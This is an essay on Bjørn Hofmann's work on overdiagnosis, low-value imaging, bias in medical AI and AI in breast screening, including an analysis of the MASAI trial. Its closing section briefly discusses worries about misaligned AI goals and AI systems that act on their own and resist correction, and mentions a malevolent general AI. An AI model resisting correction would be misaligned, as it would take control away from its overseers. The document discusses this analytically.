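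These perspectives depend on one another. A woman considering screening learns about overdiagnosis from population estimates. Those estimates depend on what professionals count as disease, which should be based on what people suffer from and how patients fare. The four wanted both the estimates and the diagnostic criteria to take more account of what individuals need to know.

Emma Grundtvig Gram, John Brodersen and colleagues in Copenhagen (2021) objected, in *Re*, to describing overdiagnosis as diagnosis that does more harm than good on balance. They divided overdiagnosis into overdetection, which means finding an abnormality that would never have caused harm, and overdefinition, which means widening a diagnosis without evidence of improved outcomes. They argued that, by definition, neither has any clinical benefit, so there is nothing to balance, and that considering benefits makes overdiagnosis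 harder to measure. Hofmann, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Authors’ reply to Grundtvig Gram et al*, answered that they had not proposed a definition. They added that the phrase "without evidence of improved outcomes" already refers to benefits, and that someone has to judge how many cases must fail to progress before a diagnosis becomes an overdiagnosis.

The reply is convincing for overdefinition, because judging whether a new threshold is too low requires asking whether it helps people. Gram's group has the better case on overdetection. In the example of the two towns, researchers can count the 15 unnecessary diagnoses without weighing benefits and harms. They need to weigh those only when they ask whether the town should offer screening. Carter, Rogers and colleagues had already suggested a sensible compromise in *The challenge of overdiagnosis begins with its definition* (2015), which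 was to use a broad term such as "too much medicine" for campaigning and a precise definition for each condition in research.

### Unnecessary imaging in Norway

Low-value imaging, meaning examinations unlikely to help the patient, is easier to study than overdiagnosis because researchers can compare a referral with guidelines without waiting decades for the outcome. From 2020 to 2023, Hofmann led the project Improving Radiological Services (IROS), with funding from the Norwegian Research Council. He regularly co-wrote papers with Elin Kjelle, Ingrid Øfsti Brandsæter and Eivind Richter Andersen.

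Hofmann's Norwegian University of Science and Technology profile lists the studies. The team reviewed international research on low-value imaging and attempts to reduce it, surveyed general practitioners and radiologists about referrals, and studied what drives unnecessary examinations. For a 2024 paper on knee MRI, they used register data to identify the proportion of scans in Norway that were potentially of low value and to estimate the cost. The scans can only be called potentially low-value because a register records that a patient had a scan but usually not everything the doctor knew when ordering it.

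Another 2024 study examined how the use of imaging varied over time and between parts of the country. Large regional differences are a reason to suspect waste in the regions with the most scans, but by Carter's point about rates, the regions with the fewest may instead be missing people who need one.

The researchers also worked with private radiology institutes to improve the quality of referrals, and they evaluated a pilot intervention to reduce low-value imaging. One evaluation was qualitative, and another was based on assessments by the people affected. These methods can help explain why an intervention is hard to carry out but cannot measure how many scans it prevents. Hofmann and colleagues from other countries drew six lessons from the attempt for people planning similar work.

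In his 2025 essay on overactivity, Hofmann cites research that identified about 100 types of imaging examination that do not help the patient. Kjelle and colleagues estimated the worldwide cost of unnecessary imaging at $66–166 billion a year. For Norway, he puts the cost at 131 million kroner a year for just four examinations: CT and MRI of the head, and MRI of the knee and lower back. He also considers queues for imaging a moral problem, because a patient who needs a scan may get worse while waiting behind people who do not need one.

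### Suffering as the purpose of medicine

Hofmann uses the term "medical overactivity" for testing, diagnosis and treatment that bring patients little or no benefit. In *Addressing the overuse-underuse paradox in healthcare* (2025), he described the resulting contradiction, in which health services provide a great deal of care that does not help while lacking the resources for care that does. He thinks overuse persists partly because people often blame doctors for doing too little but rarely for doing too much.

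This work reflects Hofmann's view of what medicine is for. In 2021 he advised starting with suffering when drawing the line between health and disease. In *Medisinens manglende moderasjon*, an essay on medicine's lack of moderation, Hofmann (2025) argues that medicine should aim to reduce pain, loss of function and suffering before it tries to promote wellbeing. He reasons that it is easier to know what is bad for people than what is good for them, and that someone's suffering creates a stronger duty to help than their lack of happiness does. He concludes that relieving suffering should come first while resources are short and many people suffer.

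In his view, medicine has drifted away from this purpose, partly because it relies on the markers he described in his thesis. Doctors also now justify treatment by future harm, and risk factors and possible early stages of disease have their own diagnostic codes. He mentions "pre-pre-pre-diabetes" as an extreme case. In the terms of his early work, medicine increasingly treats disease without illness.

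The obvious objection is that if doctors responded only to present suffering, they would fail people whose later suffering could be prevented by detecting silent disease early. The five women whom screening saved in the imaginary town felt well when doctors found their cancers, and a person with untreated high blood pressure may feel well until they have a stroke.

Hofmann acknowledges good arguments against his position, and he does not reject all early detection. In *Back to basics* he asks doctors to avoid "detection without prospective benefit", and he accepts that a society that wants screening to reduce deaths must also accept some overdiagnosis. But his appeal for moderation conflates the contrast between suffering and wellbeing with the one between present and future. A stroke in ten years is future suffering, so preventing it fits the purpose he gives medicine. His principle is most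 useful against diagnoses such as protruding ears, where the complaint is about appearance. The value of screening depends almost entirely on how well a finding predicts suffering and whether treatment can prevent it, which are empirical questions.

People may weigh even good evidence differently. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, a 2025 review, found that professionals who strongly believe that screening saves lives tend to see overdiagnosis as a minor issue, while those who worry about its harms tend to doubt the benefits, even when they define overdiagnosis in similar ways. This is a good reason to give the person who will bear the risk a fair account of the benefits and harms and let them decide. Hofmann points out that for a long time Norway's breast screening programme did not tell women about the possibility of overdiagnosis.

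## Bias in medical AI, from 2023

Hofmann first wrote about AI for Norwegian newspapers and websites. His Norwegian University of Science and Technology profile lists a 2023 article in the health newspaper *Dagens Medisin* with a title about who is responsible for errors with AI and machine learning. In 2024 the science news outlets *Gemini* and *Forskning.no* each ran an article by him with a title meaning "When robots become cleverer and wiser than people, what then of ethics?" In 2023 he also published a narrative review of biases in his own field, bioethics.

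### How much of medical AI is new?

*Artificial intelligence* (Hofmann, 2024), a comment in the journal *Digital Health*, compares the excitement about medical AI to Hans Christian Andersen's tale of the emperor's new clothes. Doctors have followed algorithms, in the broad sense of set rules for reaching a decision, since antiquity. Electrocardiogram machines have offered decision support for decades with little notice, and CT and MRI scanners use algorithms to turn measurements into images.

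He made the same point about the problems people associate with AI. AI systems "hallucinate", or produce convincing content with no basis in fact. But steel screws in a patient's body also produce false features on an MRI scan, and in the 1920s doctors claimed to have found "F-cells" in the testicles of homosexual men. Critics call AI a black box because nobody can follow how it reaches an answer, but radiologists do not understand the algorithms in their scanners either, and doctors knew that digitalis worked centuries before they knew why. Medical knowledge was also biased by gender, race and age long before AI.

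Some of these parallels are weaker than others. A radiologist may not understand how a CT scanner builds an image, but the engineers who designed it do, and they can test it on an object whose shape they know. The developers of a large neural network often cannot explain its answers. Hofmann grants that AI can be much harder to check than older tools, for example when it predicts very rare events or outcomes far in the future. The weaker parallels do not undermine his practical conclusion that hospitals should adopt an AI system because someone has shown that it helps patients, not because it is new.

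### Three sources of bias, five ethical problems

In 2024–25 Hofmann worked on the ethics of AI bias as a Stehr-Boldt Fellow at the University of Zürich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine and a Senior Fellow at the Collegium Helveticum, an institute for advanced study in Zürich. According to the project description, he wanted to find out whether existing ethical frameworks were enough for dealing with bias in medical AI or whether it required new principles.

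Hofmann answered in August 2025 with a long narrative review, *Biases in AI* (Hofmann, 2025). In a narrative review, the author selects and interprets the literature without trying to count or grade all of it. Hofmann searched Google Scholar and then PubMed for work on bias and ethics in AI, and chose 98 references. He added 53 by following up citations and 19 that a peer reviewer suggested. He accepts that such reviews have been described as "opinionated". The method is suited to mapping the problems, but it cannot establish how common each one is.

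He sorts the biases into input bias, system bias and application bias. Suppose a hospital buys a system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. If most of the photographs used in training showed pale skin, the system has input bias. System bias enters through the developers' choices, such as which unusual images to discard as errors. Application bias arises in the clinic, for instance when a busy doctor accepts the system's result without looking at the skin. The bias can also change over time, as patients or cameras change. Researchers can look for input bias by analysing the data, for system bias by measuring steps in the development process, and for application bias by comparing outcomes.

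Hofmann then names five ethical problems that follow from bias, with the acronym IBATA.

| Problem | How bias can lead to it | Some of Hofmann's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Injustice | Some groups get worse care because of race, sex, age or income | Be open about trade-offs between fairness and efficiency |
| Bad output or outcome | A wrong diagnosis or prognosis leads to poor treatment | Monitor results and relate them to pain, loss of function and suffering |
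| Autonomy (loss of) | Patients consent without knowing about the bias; doctors rely too heavily on the system | Tell people what is uncertain or unknown about the bias |
| Transformation | A system built to detect a condition comes to define it | Watch for changes in concepts and in how people adapt to a label |
| Accountability (loss of) | Nobody can trace an error to a responsible person | Make clear who answers for the outcome |

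Transformation is the least familiar of the five problems in discussions of AI, and it comes from his doctoral thesis. His example is Alzheimer's disease. If algorithms based on biological markers become the usual way to detect it, people may come to think of the disease as whatever the algorithm measures, and to fear a result more than memory loss. This is probably not a problem of bias, though. Reducing bias would at least lessen the other four problems, but a system that measured the markers perfectly, and equally well in everyone, could change the meaning of the disease just as much.

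### Why some bias remains

Hofmann mainly argues that developers can reduce bias but have not been able to remove it, so some "residual" bias remains in the systems hospitals use. He cites a systematic review of models built on electronic health records, in which 80% of the studies of bias mitigation reported better performance afterwards. Another 13.3% found the bias unchanged, and in 6.7% the result depended on the measure used. These percentages could come from as few as 15 studies (12, 2 and 1), so they may rest on very little research. They also do not measure how much bias remained in the 80% that improved.

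His most impressive figure is an 84% reduction in racial bias, achieved by changing the index variable in a commercial algorithm that identifies patients with complex health needs. The choice of variable matters because if an algorithm predicts spending as a stand-in for illness, for example, people who have trouble getting care will look healthier than they are. In a third case, researchers trained an algorithm by patient group to outline the heart on MRI scans, which substantially reduced the bias but made the algorithm impractical to use.

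These figures support a modest version of the claim, since even the best result left 16% of the measured bias. They also suggest that mitigation often works well, so a reader could reasonably conclude that developers should do much more of it before anyone talks about accepting the bias that remains. Hofmann does ask for as much mitigation as possible.

His stronger argument is that the size of a bias depends on how researchers measure fairness. He lists several competing measures without working through a case, but a hypothetical example shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose an algorithm correctly flags 80% of the people who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't, in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 200 people are ill. The algorithm flags 160 of them and 80 healthy people, so 67% of its flags are correct. In the second group, only 50 people are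 ill. The algorithm flags 40 of them and 95 healthy people, so 30% of its flags are correct. By one common measure, equalized odds, the algorithm treats the groups identically, because its error rates are the same. By another, predictive parity, it is badly biased against the second group, whose members get far more false alarms for each correct one. An algorithm that raises some false alarms cannot satisfy both measures if the disease is more common in one group.

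Other biases have gone unnoticed, or are known but have effects that people cannot estimate. Hofmann adds that concepts such as pain and suffering have several reasonable definitions, each of which would bias the results differently.

He calls the ethical issues "inevitable" in the review's subtitle, but writes that he has not argued that biases will never be eradicated, only that nobody can remove them all "yet". This caution is sensible for unnoticed biases, because better auditing may find them, but excessive for the conflict between fairness measures. No future technique will make the two percentages in the example equal while keeping the error rates the same, so somebody will have to choose which measure matters more.

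### Do ethical frameworks solve the problem?

Hofmann checked nearly twenty sets of principles and reports against the five IBATA problems to see whether general AI ethics could deal with what remains. These included the OECD's recommendation on AI, the Montréal Declaration, the OpenAI Charter and Microsoft's principles. Several address two or more of the problems, and only one addresses all five.

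The comparison records whether a document mentions or addresses a problem, which is limited evidence of how well an organization handles bias in practice. A company can mention accountability without anyone having to answer for an error, and a hospital might use a short framework that leaves out "transformation" and still handle biased output well. Hofmann says that examining every framework and regulation was beyond his scope. He discusses the European Union's AI Act only briefly, saying that it refers to fairness and accountability but gives no specific measures for the ethical issues of bias.

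He gets more support from two earlier critics. Thilo Hagendorff found that breaking an AI ethics code has no consequences, and cited experiments in which reading ethics guidelines did not significantly change software developers' decisions. Brent Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine because doctors have a shared aim, a long professional history, tested ways of putting principles into practice and legal accountability, all of which AI development lacks. These are good reasons to doubt that principles alone will change much. But they are complaints about enforcement, and a regulator that could fine manufacturers would address at least some of them.

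Hofmann's advice also overlaps with the frameworks he finds inadequate. It emphasizes transparency and accountability, which ranked first and third, with 13.6% and 11.9% of mentions, in an earlier count of AI ethics principles that he reproduces in *Biases in AI*. His additions mostly concern how people should act when they know a system is biased in ways they cannot fully describe. He recommends borrowing from research on coping with uncertainty, and from the debriefing, counselling and ethics training that help health professionals after hard moral decisions.

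A doctor who has learned to be comfortable with uncertainty may stop looking for its cause. Hofmann sees this danger and warns against "bias numbness", the attitude that nobody needs to care about bias because it is inevitable. The emphasis of his advice on consent has also changed. In 2009 he attacked broad consent to biobank research partly because donors could not understand risks that nobody had foreseen. In 2025 he treated openness about ignorance as a way to protect patients' autonomy, which is closer to the position of those who had defended broad consent.

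Hofmann did not present this as a finished method. He described a full framework for handling the ethics of bias as the next step.

### The breast screening case

The examples in the 2025 review come from skin cancer, chest X-rays, heart scans and Alzheimer's disease. For the Zürich project, Hofmann had chosen breast cancer screening as the case study. The reason, according to the project description, is that AI is already widespread in this screening and the data for training and validating it have persistent biases, often driven by overdiagnosis and overtreatment.

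An AI system learns to read mammograms from images that people have labelled. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that the developers of Vara, a commercial system used in German screening, took the labels "normal", "benign" and "malignant" from radiology reports, marked findings and biopsies. They used later screenings to confirm the normal images. Biopsies remove many false alarms from the data, but they only confirm that the cells are cancerous, so overdiagnosed cancers get the label "malignant" too.

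Suppose, for illustration, that the training data contain 100 cancers, 15 of which would never have caused harm. A model that finds all 100 gets a perfect score and repeats 15 overdiagnoses. A second model that found only the 85 dangerous cancers would score 85%. The developers would think it was worse and discard it, although it would be better for the women. The real share of harmless cancers is so uncertain that *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening*, a modelling study of the Norwegian programme, used overdiagnosis proportions of 15% in one model and 50% in another.

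This case is much harder than the algorithm with the 84% improvement, where researchers could replace a poor index variable with a better one. Here the better label would be "cancer that would have caused harm", but nobody can tell whether it applies to a cancer that screening found and doctors treated. Developers could give more weight to cancers that women noticed themselves between screenings, since those had already caused symptoms, but there are few of them. They could also leave out the types that seem least dangerous, but they would then be asking doctors to trust a system that deliberately ignores some cancers.

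### What the Swedish trial can show

The best evidence on AI in breast screening comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main result.

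In the group without AI, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, a system called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on examinations with intermediate and high scores, but radiologists were to switch on these marks only after reading the images themselves. They had instructions to call back women whose examinations were in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

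| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| of which invasive | 270 | 217 |
| of which in situ (not yet spread into surrounding tissue) | 68 | 45 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

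Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last one. They matter because screening missed them or they grew quickly. The researchers aimed to show that AI would not increase the rate of these cancers by more than 20%, and the results supported this. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish a reduction.

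Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no significant increase in false alarms. Sensitivity can't show whether they also caused more overdiagnosis, because every detected cancer counts as a success.

The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards, or about 65 more diagnoses overall in groups of almost the same size. Some of the 65 may be due to chance. Others are probably cancers that would have been found at a later screening or caused symptoms years later, and some may be overdiagnoses. If all 65 were harmless and AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to about 78%.

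The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Hernström and colleagues wrote that finding many more slow-growing cancers, such as low-grade in situ cancers, would add to overdiagnosis. They found no increase in the lowest grade, and about half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade. The extra invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Of the net increase of 53 invasive cancers, 21 were types other than luminal A, which is usually the least aggressive.

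In July 2026, an expert panel interpreted the small, node-negative cancers as a sign of real benefit "rather than overdiagnosis" in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. That goes too far, because dangerous cancers caught early and cancers that would never have grown are both small and have not spread. The absence of extra low-grade in situ cancers is better evidence, though it rules out only one source of overdiagnosis.

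Longer follow-up could help detect overdiagnosis. If AI mostly finds dangerous cancers earlier, the group screened without it should gradually catch up in the number of cancers found, and a lasting excess in the AI group would point to overdiagnosis. This works only while the two groups are still screened differently. Once clinics use AI for everyone, they will find the same harmless cancers in the comparison group, and the difference will disappear even though the overdiagnosis is real. According to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, several programmes in Sweden and Denmark have already introduced AI, largely because of staff shortages, and randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK.

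Even with perfect follow-up, the MASAI trial could not measure the kind of overdiagnosis in Hofmann's case study, which an AI system learns from its training data. All the women in the trial were screened, and pathologists judged the cancers in both groups by the same standard. If radiologists with and without AI found 15 harmless cancers in each group, the comparison would show no difference. Measuring this overdiagnosis would require a group without screening.

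The same limitation affects other favourable studies. Under a heading about using AI to reduce over-detection, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI, false positives in Denmark's programme fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, while cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings. Fewer false alarms among healthy women are a real gain, but the drop does not show whether overdiagnosis fell, and some of the additional cancers found could be overdiagnosed.

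### Wider AI risks

Hofmann has written little about the larger dangers that people associate with advanced AI. In the 2024 comment, he considered the worries that AI's goals will not match human ones and that people may find AI hard to control. He called these worries warranted but "neither new nor unique". For comparison, he pointed to doctors' reliance on markers instead of outcomes such as survival.

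This is a fair parallel for an AI system that leads a hospital to pursue the wrong target, but it fits worries about controlling AI less well. Doctors who discover that a blood marker is misleading can stop using it, while people who worry about control are often thinking of systems that could act on their own and resist correction.

In the 2025 review Hofmann again rejected "AI exceptionalism", the treatment of AI as a special case, because bias affects all kinds of health decisions and many other technologies raise similar problems. This is not entirely consistent with his statement that AI biases add "a new type of uncertainty". He thought the ethics of AI bias was pressing because of the hype around AI and because people sometimes adopted it uncritically. He left for further work the political abuse of AI, machine consciousness, and the danger of a malevolent artificial general intelligence,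 a hostile system with broad human-like abilities.
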